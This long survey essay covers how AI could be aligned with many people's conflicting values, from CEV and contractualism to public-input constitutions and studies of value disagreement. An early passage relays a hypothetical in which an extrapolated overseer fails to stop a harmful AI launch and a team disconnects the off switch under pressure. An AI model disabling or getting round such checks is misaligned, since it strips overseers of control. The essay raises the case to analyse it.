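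A check that relies on extrapolation can also share the flaws of what it checks. In *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, Cederborg imagines designers who have an AI extrapolate a man called Steve and give the result an off switch. The designers have misunderstood what a human mind is, so the result is built from the details of Steve's neurons but isn't really Steve. It sees that the AI's goal is terrible, but it also knows that it isn't human, feels that it has no right to block a human project, and lets the launch go ahead. The contributors' vote could go wrong in a similar way if it used the same faulty method as the plan under review.

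Cederborg also worries that if the switch keeps stopping the launch while a rival is close to finishing, a sensible team may decide that it is broken and disconnect it. He doesn't object to having a judge. He compares it to a seat belt, which is dangerous only to a driver who thinks it makes crashes harmless. An ordinary human judge would avoid the error about Steve's mind, but might react to the future as the Greeks did.

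### What Yudkowsky has said about CEV since

People often claim that Yudkowsky disowned CEV as soon as he published it. The LessWrong Wiki's December 2023 revision included a sentence about CEV being obsolete almost immediately, but that sentence was gone by April 2026.

He did call the 2004 paper "already obsolete" in its own text, and he wrote that he might scrap CEV entirely in 2005. But his complaint was narrower than the wiki's sentence suggests. He had been confusing CEV as a first step, used to ask humanity what should replace it, with CEV as a pleasant arrangement to live under. He kept it as a first step and decided that his detailed rules about coherence mostly belonged to the other purpose. A note at the start says the text "isn't too far from the mark".

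Yudkowsky kept the idea of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), and Arbital's page on it, last updated in August 2023, still presents it as the ideal goal for an autonomous superintelligence, though not for a first AI. Even a phrase like "know more" is so hard to define that the AI might first have to learn to do what people mean. As in Soares's plan, a limited AI would come first, and CEV is what everyone could agree to try next. Yudkowsky was more doubtful in his 2023 note on the parliamentary flaw, where he wrote that CEV probably wasn't a good thing for humans of present-day intelligence to attempt, however long they deliberated.

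In *Aligned to whom?* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares call coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) "our own stab" at the question. They recommend extrapolating what all living humans would want as the obvious default, without claiming it is ideal. They raise CEV partly to reassure readers that a workable answer may exist, though they regard debating it now as a distraction.

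## Shared rules instead of merged values

An AI that follows CEV acts only where people's considered wishes agree. Under a more modest approach, people can keep wanting different things and need to agree only on how an AI should treat them. The teenager and the grandparent who share a household robot may never like the same music, but both might accept a rule that the robot plays music aloud until nine in the evening and through headphones after that. The robot can follow this rule without knowing how much either cares about music.

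*Contractualism* is the view that the right rules are the ones people could reasonably agree to, or could not reasonably reject. Contractualists who work on AI think a system can serve many people without a combined utility function.

### Why preferences may be the wrong target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues begin with a single user, whose preferences will change over time. If she changes her mind because she has learned something, an AI can treat her later preferences as better informed. But she may come to prefer an addictive app to seeing her friends, or stop wanting things that an oppressive family would never let her have. Her old and new preferences then conflict, and the preferences alone don't determine which set the AI should follow.

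They would instead align each AI with standards for its role. A good assistant, on their account, admits it may be wrong about what the user wants. When she faces a hard choice, it helps her understand the options and leaves the decision to her. It lets her values develop without manipulating them, and it refuses to help her harm others. Such an assistant might remind the smoker that he is trying to quit, then order the cigarettes if he still wants them.

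Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already do something similar but describe it as alignment with preferences. Developers usually ask raters which of two answers is more helpful or less harmful, rather than which one they would enjoy, so the raters' choices are evidence about a standard. The field rarely makes this distinction. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 frequently cited papers on aligning AI with values and found that most never define values and instead use preferences.

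The distinction matters more when an AI serves many people. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a model that writes out copyrighted stories. Adding up their answers measures their enjoyment, but the copyright holders have a claim that is just as strong when they are outnumbered. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the holders might deserve a veto. If most raters don't recognise an antisemitic trope, a majority vote will teach the model that the trope is harmless. The people it harms are likely to know more about it, so there is a case for giving their judgements extra weight.

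Someone who favours adding up utilities could accept much of this, and add up people's welfare instead of their stated preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves distinguish the rule developers use in training from the standard that makes its results right or wrong. Their proposal departs further from Harsanyi's by replacing the idea of one AI that serves all humanity with many AI systems, each following norms that the people concerned have agreed on for it. This suits tutors and medical assistants, but helps less with a sovereign AI powerful enough to overrule all the others.

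### Gabriel's three routes to fair principles

In 2020 Gabriel proposed looking for principles for AI that people with different moral beliefs could all regard as fair, and described three ways to find them. Gabriel argued against trying to find the true morality and program it into machines. Even someone who had found it couldn't prove it to everybody else, so building it into a powerful AI would mean imposing it on people who reasonably disagreed.

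One approach is to look for an *overlapping consensus*, Rawls's term for agreement on the same principles for different reasons. Human rights may be an example. Some people support them because they think life is sacred, some because they see rights as part of a contract between citizens and the state, and others because they think rights promote welfare. An AI could respect human rights without deciding which of these reasons is correct.

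But the rights with the most support are mostly protections against things like violence. They rule out some actions but don't determine which of the permitted ones an AI should choose. Rights to healthcare or education would provide more guidance, but fewer people accept them. People can also endorse the same principle but disagree about what it means. Jobin and colleagues compared 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI in 2019, and many endorsed the same five principles: transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. The guidelines differed substantially over what these words meant and how to put them into practice. Companies had written more of them than any other kind of organisation, and very few came from Africa, Central Asia, or South and Central America.

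Gabriel's next approach is to ask what principles people would choose behind a *veil of ignorance*, another of Rawls's ideas. They can't favour themselves because they don't know who they will be or what they will believe. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe and open to human control, and would probably oppose large gaps between those who gain from it and those who lose.

Suppose someone must choose between P, Q and R before learning whether she will be Ana, Ben or Chloe. If their original utilities are comparable and she has an equal chance of being each of them, her expected utility is 6.7 under P or Q and 10 under R. Harsanyi thought that people behind the veil would maximise expected utility, so he would expect her to choose R. Rawls thought they would protect themselves against the worst position, which is worth 0 under P and R but 6 under Q, so he would expect her to choose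 Q. The veil removes her bias but doesn't settle how she should treat risk. She also still has to make an interpersonal comparison between Ana's life and Chloe's.

The last route is to have people discuss and vote on an AI's principles, rather than have the AI combine their preferences every time it acts. Developers might fill in the minor rules, while the fundamental ones would need public approval. The losers of a fair vote have a reason to accept the result even if they still think it is wrong. Gabriel recognised that voting on principles would bring back the paradoxes of voting and the question of who gets a vote. CERTAIN's *New AISoLA contribution on Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* summarises a paper arguing that democratic procedures are harder to defend than people commonly think. The paper recommends combining public input with expert judgement and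 institutional safeguards.

### Testing the veil

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested the veil of ignorance on real people in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*. They recruited 2,508 participants for five online studies and analysed the results from 2,101 of them. Each participant played a tree-harvesting game in a group with three computer programs, which participants in most of the studies believed were human. Some positions in the group produced a much larger harvest than others.

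Participants chose a principle for an AI assistant, which could either help the worst-off players or collect as many trees as possible by helping the players who were already doing well. Some participants knew their own position when they chose, and the others chose behind the veil of ignorance.

In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 9.3 times as high behind the veil as without it, and in the next three they were between 2.2 and 4.5 times as high. The veil had an effect even in the fourth study, where participants knew the others were programs. People's explanations suggest they were thinking more about fairness than about their own risk. In the first study, mentioning fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, and attitude to risk for 6.5%.

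Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether people would stand by their choice. After the game, they moved participants to new positions and asked them to choose again with full knowledge. In the second study, some participants who had chosen to help the worst-off now stood to lose by it. Of these, 66% kept to their choice if they had first made it behind the veil, compared with 30% of those who had known their position from the start. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest and no longer benefited from it, about a third kept to their choice, whether or not they had first made it behind the veil.

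In the fifth study, which was about as large as the first, the veil had no clear effect on which principle people chose. Weidinger and colleagues had replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", though participants could still see charts of the results. Part of the original effect may therefore have come from wording that drew attention to "the players who are most disadvantaged". Participants also had little at stake and chose between only two principles, both written by the researchers. The studies support using a veil to make people's choices less selfish, but they don't show that people behind one would agree on a full set of rules for AI.

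### Claims instead of wants

In a later paper, *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and the philosopher Geoff Keeling describe alignment as the fair treatment of people's claims. They criticise two popular targets: following human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both give an AI too little guidance when it deals with several parties in many settings, and that both leave out the need to justify what the AI does to the people it affects. Gabriel and Keeling would align AI with principles that come from a fair process, which they expect to produce different principles for different settings.

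Unlike a want, a claim rests on a reason that other people can assess. Ted, whose program screens job applications, has a claim to a useful shortlist, and the applicants have a claim to fair consideration. An applicant who wants the job desperately has no stronger claim to fair treatment than one who would quite like it. Exaggerating how much she cares would therefore gain her nothing, though it helped Ana when the AI added up utilities. An applicant could still lie about the facts that support her claim, such as her qualifications.

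But someone has to decide what each party is entitled to. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a 2024 report, considers settling this with a set of rules that defines each party's claims, and says the rules should come from fair public deliberation. The approach therefore depends on the quality of that deliberation, and the report expresses hope for fairer and more participatory processes than those that exist now.

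### Whether choosing rules is aggregation again

If people disagree about which rules an AI should follow, somebody has to combine their opinions about rules. Halpern and colleagues raise this objection to the written lists of principles, often called constitutions, that some companies use in training. They see a constitution as the result of combining people's preferences about principles. Ana, Ben and Chloe's rankings of three constitutions could produce a cycle just as easily as their rankings of P, Q and R did.

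One reply is that people have to agree on much less. The robot's household needs a rule about music after nine, which is easier to agree on than a ranking of every possible evening. The family members can also support the rule for different reasons, and change it if it works badly. Countries have long had constitutions without settling how to compare their citizens' utilities. The reply is persuasive when nearly everyone can accept some rule. But countries have usually adopted their constitutions by some kind of vote and often over strong objections.

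Contractualists can also say they don't combine preferences in the usual sense. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, a rule is acceptable only if no individual could reasonably reject it. Each person objects on her own behalf, so a million people's mild annoyance can't add up to outweigh one person's serious injury, whereas in Harsanyi's sum it can.

An AI would need a way to tell which objection is most serious. One simple method measures each person's complaint by how far an option falls short of their favourite, then picks the option whose largest complaint is smallest. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, the largest complaint is 30 against P, 22 against Q and 10 against R, so R wins. If we divide Chloe's utilities by three, the largest complaints become 10 against P, about 7.3 against Q and 10 against R, so Q wins. The result depends on how Chloe's losses compare with Ana's, even though the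 method never adds their utilities together. Scanlon would also consider reasons other than the size of a loss, but then people have to agree on which reasons count.

A further reply accepts that full agreement is out of reach and looks for approximations. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose giving an AI several ways to estimate what people would agree to. It could ask them to negotiate, which is slow and expensive. It could simulate the negotiation using models of the people involved, or ask what would happen if everyone acted in the same way. In routine cases it could apply a rule that earlier negotiations had produced. The AI would choose the method with the highest expected value of

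(g₁ × g₂ × … × gₙ) − C,

where g₁ is the first person's gain over what she would get without cooperating, and so on for all n people, and C is the cost of using the method. The product is the one in Nash's bargaining rule.

This is a sensible way to think about when negotiation is worthwhile, but the formula's answer depends on the size of each person's utility units. Suppose a ready-made rule tells the AI to choose Q, which has a product of 288, while a simulated negotiation would find the lottery between P and R, which has a product of about 444. If the simulation costs 100 more than the rule, it is worth running, since it adds about 156. But if Chloe's utilities are divided by three, the products fall to 96 and about 148, the simulation adds only about 52, and the AI should use the rule. Nash's rule alone doesn't have this problem, which arises from subtracting a cost from the product.

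Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one way to state their idea, and say that much of their approach would still hold under a different definition of a good agreement. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin, two of Levine's co-authors, later suggested changing the approach to centre on impartial deliberation. That fits Gabriel's veil of ignorance better than bargaining does, because people who bargain keep whatever advantages they start with.

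The objection is right that contractualists need a rule for choosing rules. Still, a public vote on twenty principles is easier to inspect and reverse than a calculation over billions of utility functions, and it can leave people, rather than the AI, to decide most of what they care about.

### Asking the public

Constitutional AI is Anthropic's method for training a model on written principles. The model answers a prompt, criticises its answer using the principles, and rewrites it. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers. An AI then judges which of two answers better follows the principles, and developers use its choices instead of human raters' choices to train a reward model. The principles therefore matter a great deal, and at first Anthropic's own staff chose them.

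In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 American adults to help write a different list, in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. They sought a sample representative by age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online tool for finding agreement in large groups, to vote on existing statements or add their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, according to *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025).

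Most statements had broad support, but Polis identified two groups with different opinions. They disagreed about whether an AI should put the needs of marginalised communities first, actively correct historical injustices, or put the common good ahead of individual rights. Anthropic built the public constitution from statements that both groups supported, and trained a model on it. The company found that this model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and did about as well on language and mathematics tests.

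The experiment showed that a company can train a working model on principles from the public. The consensus is less impressive than it sounds, because the average participant voted on only about 34 statements, or 3% of the total. Leaving out the statements that divided people also avoided the hardest part of the problem. A model still has to respond when someone asks about reparations for slavery, and if its constitution omits the issue, the rest of its training determines the answer.

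A 2024 experiment by Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman tried to identify the values underlying such disagreements. A chatbot asked 500 Americans how an AI should respond to difficult requests, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It kept asking what they thought was important in that situation until it could describe the value behind their opinion. Other participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another would become wiser. The researchers combined these judgements in a *moral graph*, which has an arrow from each value to those that participants considered wiser in the same situation. An AI could then act on the values that the arrows point to.

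About 89% of participants thought the final graph was fair, even if other people hadn't judged their value the wisest. Some of the values that did well came from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, although the researchers gave these participants no extra weight. This is encouraging, but people may agree more easily on which value is wiser than on which answer the AI should give. Two people who both value helping the girl to think for herself may still disagree about what the AI should tell her. The researchers also had to choose an aggregation rule for counting the arrows.

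OpenAI used public opinion to check its Model Spec, a public document it had already written to describe how its models should behave. In 2025 the company asked more than 1,000 people from various countries to rank possible answers to contentious prompts, then compared their rankings with what the document implied. The rankings mostly matched the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI had the final say, and it changed some passages but rejected other changes.

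### What the developers' principles say

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude contains some contractualist language. It asks Claude to act, where feasible, in ways that a very wide range of people could reasonably accept, and to take seriously the perspective of those who would object. On divisive political questions, Claude should by default give balanced information and keep its own opinions to itself. The document compares this role to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant.

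OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on an order of authority. The company's rules come first, then the instructions of the business using the model, then those of the user. Within these limits, the model should by default be objective, and should describe the main positions fairly when people disagree about values. It doesn't have to give equal space to claims that the evidence contradicts.

Both documents address disagreement mainly by keeping the model from taking sides. That works when someone asks the model to explain the abortion debate, but it gives less guidance when the model has to act. An agent that sorts job applications, for example, can't stay neutral between the applicants. Each company also wrote and approved its own document, so the principles may be acceptable to many people without having come from the fair process that Gabriel and Keeling want.

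### Rules that don't decide the case

Even with an agreed list of principles, someone has to apply them. Suppose one principle requires an AI to be honest and another requires it to reduce a patient's anxiety. If a patient asks about a frightening diagnosis, two raters who accept both principles may prefer different answers. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) calls this freedom to choose *alignment discretion* and proposes ways to measure it in the data that developers use for training. Judges have discretion too, but they normally have to explain their decisions in public. The paper warns that a published list of principles can create a false impression of ethical compliance if the raters' unexamined choices largely determine how the AI behaves.

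*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) cites findings that the principles conflict, or fail to favour either answer, in a substantial part of the data. Razeghi also points out that a model makes many of its judgements only when it answers real users. An auditor who checks the model against a fixed collection of answers can therefore miss failures in the answers it actually gives.

Schuster and Kilov conclude that public approval of a constitution doesn't make the model's decisions legitimate. They imagine citizens who, after proper debate, vote for the principles of an AI that advises judges on criminal sentences and choose its training examples. The AI then recommends long prison terms for minor drug offences, perhaps because it has learned to rank the common good above correcting past injustices. The citizens never voted for that ranking, couldn't have predicted it, and may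 not be able to find out why the AI adopted it.

This sets a demanding standard, since voters can't predict how human judges will apply a law either. But voters know that a judge has to give reasons and that a higher court can overturn the decision. Schuster and Kilov want similar arrangements for AI, with indirect democratic oversight like that of government agencies and reasons that people can challenge. They add that the reasons must match how the AI really reached its decision. People couldn't usefully appeal against a plausible excuse produced afterwards.

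### Leaving room for difference

People need fewer shared rules if an AI doesn't have to treat everyone in the same way. *Pluralistic alignment* means designing AI to represent or serve several sets of values instead of one average. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three kinds of it in 2024:

- An *Overton* pluralistic model gives the range of reasonable answers to a question. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable.)
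- A *steerable* model answers from whichever perspective someone asks it to take.
- A *distributional* model gives different answers in the same proportions as some population would.

Suppose 70% of a country's people think eating meat is acceptable and 30% think it is wrong. An Overton model would explain both views. A steerable model could answer as a Jain or as a cattle farmer. In about 70% of conversations, a distributional model would answer that eating meat is acceptable, and in the other 30% that it is wrong. That would be useful to a researcher simulating an opinion poll, but odd for a person seeking advice, who would get one of the two answers at random.

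All three still need limits. Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable enough for the Overton model to include, which perspectives users may choose, and which population the distributional model should copy. These are smaller decisions than choosing one answer for everybody, but they may not seem smaller to people whose views a developer calls unreasonable.

Ordinary training makes it harder to represent many people's values. Halpern and colleagues describe *preference collapse*, in which a model trained heavily on one reward model concentrates on a few high-scoring answers and loses much of its variety. Majority views then become even more dominant in its output than they are among the public.

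### Several reward models instead of one

Developers could preserve more disagreement by training several reward models. The usual method sorts raters into groups, by demographics or similar choices, and fits one model to each. In 2025, Halpern, Micha, Procaccia and Shapira proposed a method that needs no groups. It looks for a small set of weighted reward models that matches how the population splits over every pair of answers. If 60% of people prefer A to B, models with about 60% of the total weight should score A higher.

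In the Borda example, three people ranked the answers P, Q, R and two ranked them Q, R, P. No single reward model could match their votes, but two can match them exactly if one ranks the answers P, Q, R with a weight of 60% and the other ranks them Q, R, P with a weight of 40%. Together they give P 60% support against Q, and Q 100% support against R.

A developer can use such a set of reward models in ways similar to Sorensen's three kinds of pluralism. The AI can show the answers that different models score highest, use the model closest to a particular user's views, or pick a model at random according to the weights. It can also try to write a compromise statement that all the models would score highly.

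However, the reward models may not correspond to real groups of people. Suppose the population splits evenly on every pair of three answers, P, Q and R. Half the people might rank them P, Q, R and the other half R, Q, P, so that Q is everybody's second choice. But the votes would look the same if half ranked them P, R, Q and the other half Q, R, P, making R everybody's second choice. Both sets of reward models fit the votes perfectly, so a developer looking for a compromise could choose the wrong answer.

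### A model for each person

Personalisation goes further and gives every user her own reward function. Few people will rate enough answers to train one from scratch. Developers can instead learn a few reward components from everyone, such as one for detail and one for warmth, and estimate only how much weight each user gives them. A handful of a user's choices may be enough to estimate her weights. A small addition to the shared language model then adapts its answers to her.

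Personalisation could reduce some of the harm that averaging causes. A personalised assistant for college applicants could mention the Pell Grant to a student from a poor family, if it had enough information to recognise that she needed it. It wouldn't have to weigh her large gain against the slight boredom of other applicants.

But an assistant that learns what a user likes to hear may tell her little else. Halpern and colleagues note that some researchers want to limit personalisation because they worry it narrows the information people receive and reinforces their existing beliefs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' objection to preferences also applies to each personalised model. If a user's choices reflect an addiction or a passing mood, a model fitted closely to those choices will serve the addiction or the mood.

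### When the answer affects somebody else

Personalisation is also limited, however good the information about the user, because many of the decisions people want AI to make affect other people. An assistant can write in whatever style its user likes without affecting anyone else. But if car owners could each choose the values of their own self-driving car, many would probably tell it to protect its passengers, and pedestrians would then bear more of the risk, whatever their own values were.

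Schuster and Kilov argue that AI makes this kind of problem more serious because it acts consistently on a large scale. Human drivers react unpredictably in an emergency, so the danger falls on people more or less at random. A million cars running the same software would endanger the same kind of person every time. A society that allowed this would have set a policy about whose lives to protect, even if it never discussed one.

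Organ transplants leave even less room for difference. Suppose two patients need a kidney and the hospital has only one. A personal AI for each patient could argue for that patient, but the hospital would need a single decision. An Overton model could describe several views about who should get the kidney, but that would not decide who gets it. A distributional model could pick one of those views at random, and the patients' chances would then depend on how popular each view was.

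People could agree on a rule in advance. Schuster and Kilov give the example of whether a history of substance abuse should affect someone's place on the waiting list. If the public debated this and held a referendum, voters would know what they were voting for, and the losers would have a reason to accept the result. An AI trained on thousands of people's judgements about particular patients might apply much the same policy without anyone having voted for it.

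A lottery could give the patient with the weaker claim a chance at the kidney. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk about randomness in automated decisions, draws on the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. Always choosing the stronger claim would give the weaker one no recognition. If one patient's claim is three times as strong as the other's, a lottery could give them chances of 75% and 25%. But the patient with the weaker claim would then get the kidney a quarter of the time, which may be hard to defend if she is also much less likely to survive the operation.

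The lottery also depends on the three-to-one figure. Wojtowicz and colleagues' kidney data suggest that people might readily accept a shared list of relevant features, but a hospital using that list would still need a vote or another aggregation rule to set the weights.

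## How far people's values conflict

A hospital needs a vote on how to weigh patients' claims only if people disagree about the weights. If nearly everyone agreed about such things, or would agree after thinking them over, it would hardly matter which rule an AI used to combine their values. The difficulty of aligning AI with many people's values therefore depends partly on how much people disagree and how much they would still disagree after reflection.

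### Three meanings of "human values"

People often say that humans share "human values" and that an AI without them would be dangerous. Whether humans share them depends on what the phrase means.

"People's values" can mean what individuals want for themselves. Ana wants money, status and a long life for herself, and Ben wants the same things for himself. Although their desires are almost identical, one of them will be disappointed if they both apply for the same job. A second job would resolve that conflict, but making their desires even more similar would not.

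"Human values" can also mean the values people share, such as health, honesty and protection from violence. Most people in most cultures think murder is worse than assault, and assault worse than theft. But people who share a value may still disagree about how much it matters and whom it protects; societies that kept slaves, for example, also had laws against murder.

"Values" can also mean what people believe is right for everyone. Someone who believes abortion is murder wants other people not to have abortions, and giving her more money or her own AI will not satisfy her.

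Most of the papers that Smart and colleagues read use preferences in place of values, which blurs these meanings. A taste for short answers, a wish for a better job and an objection to abortion can all appear in a reward model's training data as a choice of answer A over answer B, although they cause very different amounts of conflict.

### Same direction, different strength

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) asked visitors to a website what a self-driving car should do if its brakes failed and it had to kill one of two groups. It collected 39.6 million decisions from more than two million people in 233 countries and territories. The scenarios varied nine features, including the characters' number, age, sex and species, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

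Three preferences stood out worldwide: saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. About 493,000 participants also gave their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed any of the nine preferences. Men and women both tended to save women, for example, but women did so more.

Countries differed more in how strong the preferences were. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters. People in the eastern cluster, which included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, had a much weaker preference for saving the young. People in the southern cluster, mostly Latin American countries, had a weaker preference for saving humans over pets and a stronger preference for saving women.

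Individuals can also disagree a lot even when the world as a whole leans one way. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones. If one group or the other has to die, people saved the young about 75% of the time and the old about 25%, though some of those choices probably depended on other details, such as who was jaywalking. Such disagreement helps explain how Wojtowicz and colleagues could find narrow majorities in trolley problems despite the shared leaning.

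The participants chose to visit the site, so they don't represent their countries, and their choices in an online game may not reflect considered views about public policy. In 2017 a German ethics commission ruled that cars must not distinguish between people by age in such dilemmas, which contradicts one of the strongest preferences in the data.

### Whether countries are becoming more alike

The World Values Survey has put the same questions to representative samples of people since 1981. Countries' answers have mostly moved further apart, which is not what we would expect if trade, wealth and the internet were giving humanity a common outlook. Across 76 countries with results from more than one round, answers to 27 of 40 questions about values diverged between 1981 and 2022. The spread between countries grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, and by 42% on whether children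 should learn obedience.

Australia and Pakistan, for example, have diverged on the importance of obedience in children. In their first surveys, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named it as an important quality in a child. In the latest, the figures were 18% and 49%.

Most of the divergence happened in the earlier rounds, and countries in the same region have grown more alike. But the widest gaps opened over sexuality, divorce, abortion and euthanasia, where people have views about how others may live. An AI can't settle these disagreements by giving each person what they want for themselves.

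Education might bring people's values closer together. *Higher education predicts global cultural similarity to WEIRD countries* (2026) finds that more educated people around the world have values closer to those of English-speaking countries and Western Europe. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) Income didn't show the same pattern. The finding could support the view that people will agree once they know more, but universities teach a culture as well as facts. Students may have absorbed their teachers' outlook without discovering anything that would persuade a better-informed traditionalist.

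### What people want from a chatbot

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to rate how much different qualities in an AI mattered to them, from 0 to 100. Being factual, fluent and helpful each averaged between 86 and 89. Being aligned with the respondents' own values averaged 54, with answers spread widely on both sides.

The participants then talked to 21 language models and rated their answers. In the American sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a person's favourite when it appeared with three others chosen at random. That is well above the 25% expected if all four were equally popular, but most people would have preferred one of the other three.

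Participants also described in their own words how an AI should behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* sorts these descriptions by the values they mention. Truthfulness came up in 49% of them, and no other value came up in more than a quarter. Even truthfulness meant different things to different people. Some wanted the consensus of experts, some wanted every side of an argument, and some wanted unpopular facts that they thought others were suppressing.

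The low figures for other values are weak evidence of conflict, because the descriptions averaged only 40 words and a person who doesn't mention politeness may still want it. Open disagreement is stronger evidence. Of the 162 people who mentioned safety restrictions, 65% wanted them and 23% objected to them, often because they saw them as censorship. Of the 229 who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it and 33% didn't. One person wanted an AI that could "create the illusion that it can empathize", while another found the idea of a social AI "very creepy".

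### Style and substance

Many disagreements about AI answers are less serious than that. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two collections of paired answers, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had judged each pair. After setting aside cases where everyone was nearly indifferent, they found that raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. They then read a sample of the disagreements and recorded the likely causes, sometimes more than one for the same pair:

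| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Layout | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Whether to refuse for safety | 16% | 0% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |

In one pair of answers about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one was 356 words long and the other 53. An AI can resolve a disagreement over which is better by asking the user how much she wants to read. In another pair, about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one answer was a list of methods and the other was that there are none. Asking the user doesn't resolve that disagreement, because the pet also has an interest in the answer.

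A high rate of disagreement can therefore be weak evidence that people's values conflict. Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, had 1,095 Americans and Germans rate answers to questions involving gender. About three people rated each answer on five-point scales for qualities such as toxicity and helpfulness, and their ratings differed 85% of the time, counting differences of only one point. If three raters hesitated between the same two neighbouring points and each picked one at random, their ratings would differ 75% of the time.

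Ali and colleagues also found that men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and that conservatives rated them as 27.9% more sensitive than liberals did. But people within each group also disagreed a great deal, so a separate model for women or for conservatives would still average over many opinions.

Experts can disagree about matters with much higher stakes. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, a 2026 paper, reports how specialists rated AI answers about mental health, including whether the AI kept appropriate boundaries with the user. Of the 170 answers that one rater scored 4 out of 5 on boundaries, another rater scored 163 a 2. The raters were applying different standards, since carelessness wouldn't produce such a regular gap. Averaging their scores to 3 would give a score that neither thought correct.

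### Disagreement that the data can't record

If people's tastes in AI differed greatly, a model trained on one person's ratings should please that person much more than a model trained on everyone's. Kirk, Liu and colleagues tested this in *PRISM-X* (2026) by inviting PRISM participants back after two years. The 530 who returned compared four versions of a model without knowing which was which. On the first answer, they chose a version tuned to their own past ratings 31.8% of the time and a version tuned to everyone's pooled ratings 28.5%. They chose the original model 22.0% of the time, and a version that received a written description of the participant 17.7%.

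So most of the improvement came from what people had in common. Part of this was a shared preference for longer answers. Each extra 100 characters in the first answer multiplied the odds of choosing it by 1.57. People's stated wishes were also stable, as 92% said their descriptions from 2023 still reflected what they wanted.

But the experiment could find only differences that the earlier ratings had captured. People had supplied fewer than 50 ratings each on average, and had rated only answers that existing models wrote. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) explains why these limits matter, drawing on a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The survey used answers written to represent different values. For instance, answers to someone grieving might offer comfort based on religious faith or a secular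 reminder that healing takes time.

In every country, people's choices centred on balanced answers, but many people leaned clearly towards traditional or secular values, and towards security or self-expression. When 21 models answered the same questions in English, nearly all their answers leaned secular and self-expressive, which matched only 41% of the people. In most cases, a model could write four answers without producing a traditional one. If raters see only those four, a devout person and an atheist may choose the same answer and appear to agree.

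Zhang and colleagues got much more varied answers when they asked a model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values. So low disagreement in ordinary training data is poor evidence that people want the same things.

### What changes when people talk

People might disagree mainly because they haven't heard one another's reasons. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how free discussion can lead to agreement. The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain, who mostly worked in small groups on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

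Each member of a group wrote an opinion. An AI drafted many group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and chose one by running a simulated election. The members criticised the winning statement, and the AI used their criticisms to write a new one.

Participants preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The revised statements included points from people in the minority while still respecting the majority's position. The effect is modest but useful. But the system searches for wording that people will endorse, and two people can endorse the same sentence for different reasons or because it is vague. Someone also had to choose an aggregation rule for counting the predicted rankings in the simulated election.

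*Deliberative polling* gives people more time to think about the issues than an ordinary poll does. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, provide balanced briefings, let people discuss the issues in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. In 2019, 523 American voters spent a long weekend near Dallas discussing five issues, including immigration and health care. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) found that the two parties' supporters moved considerably closer together, compared with a control group that didn't take part. The share of participating Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to have to return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%.

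Other deliberative polls have produced less agreement but have helped in a different way. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) found that people generally didn't agree more after deliberating, but their rankings became closer to *single-peaked*. Rankings are single-peaked when the options can be placed along a line so that each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite.

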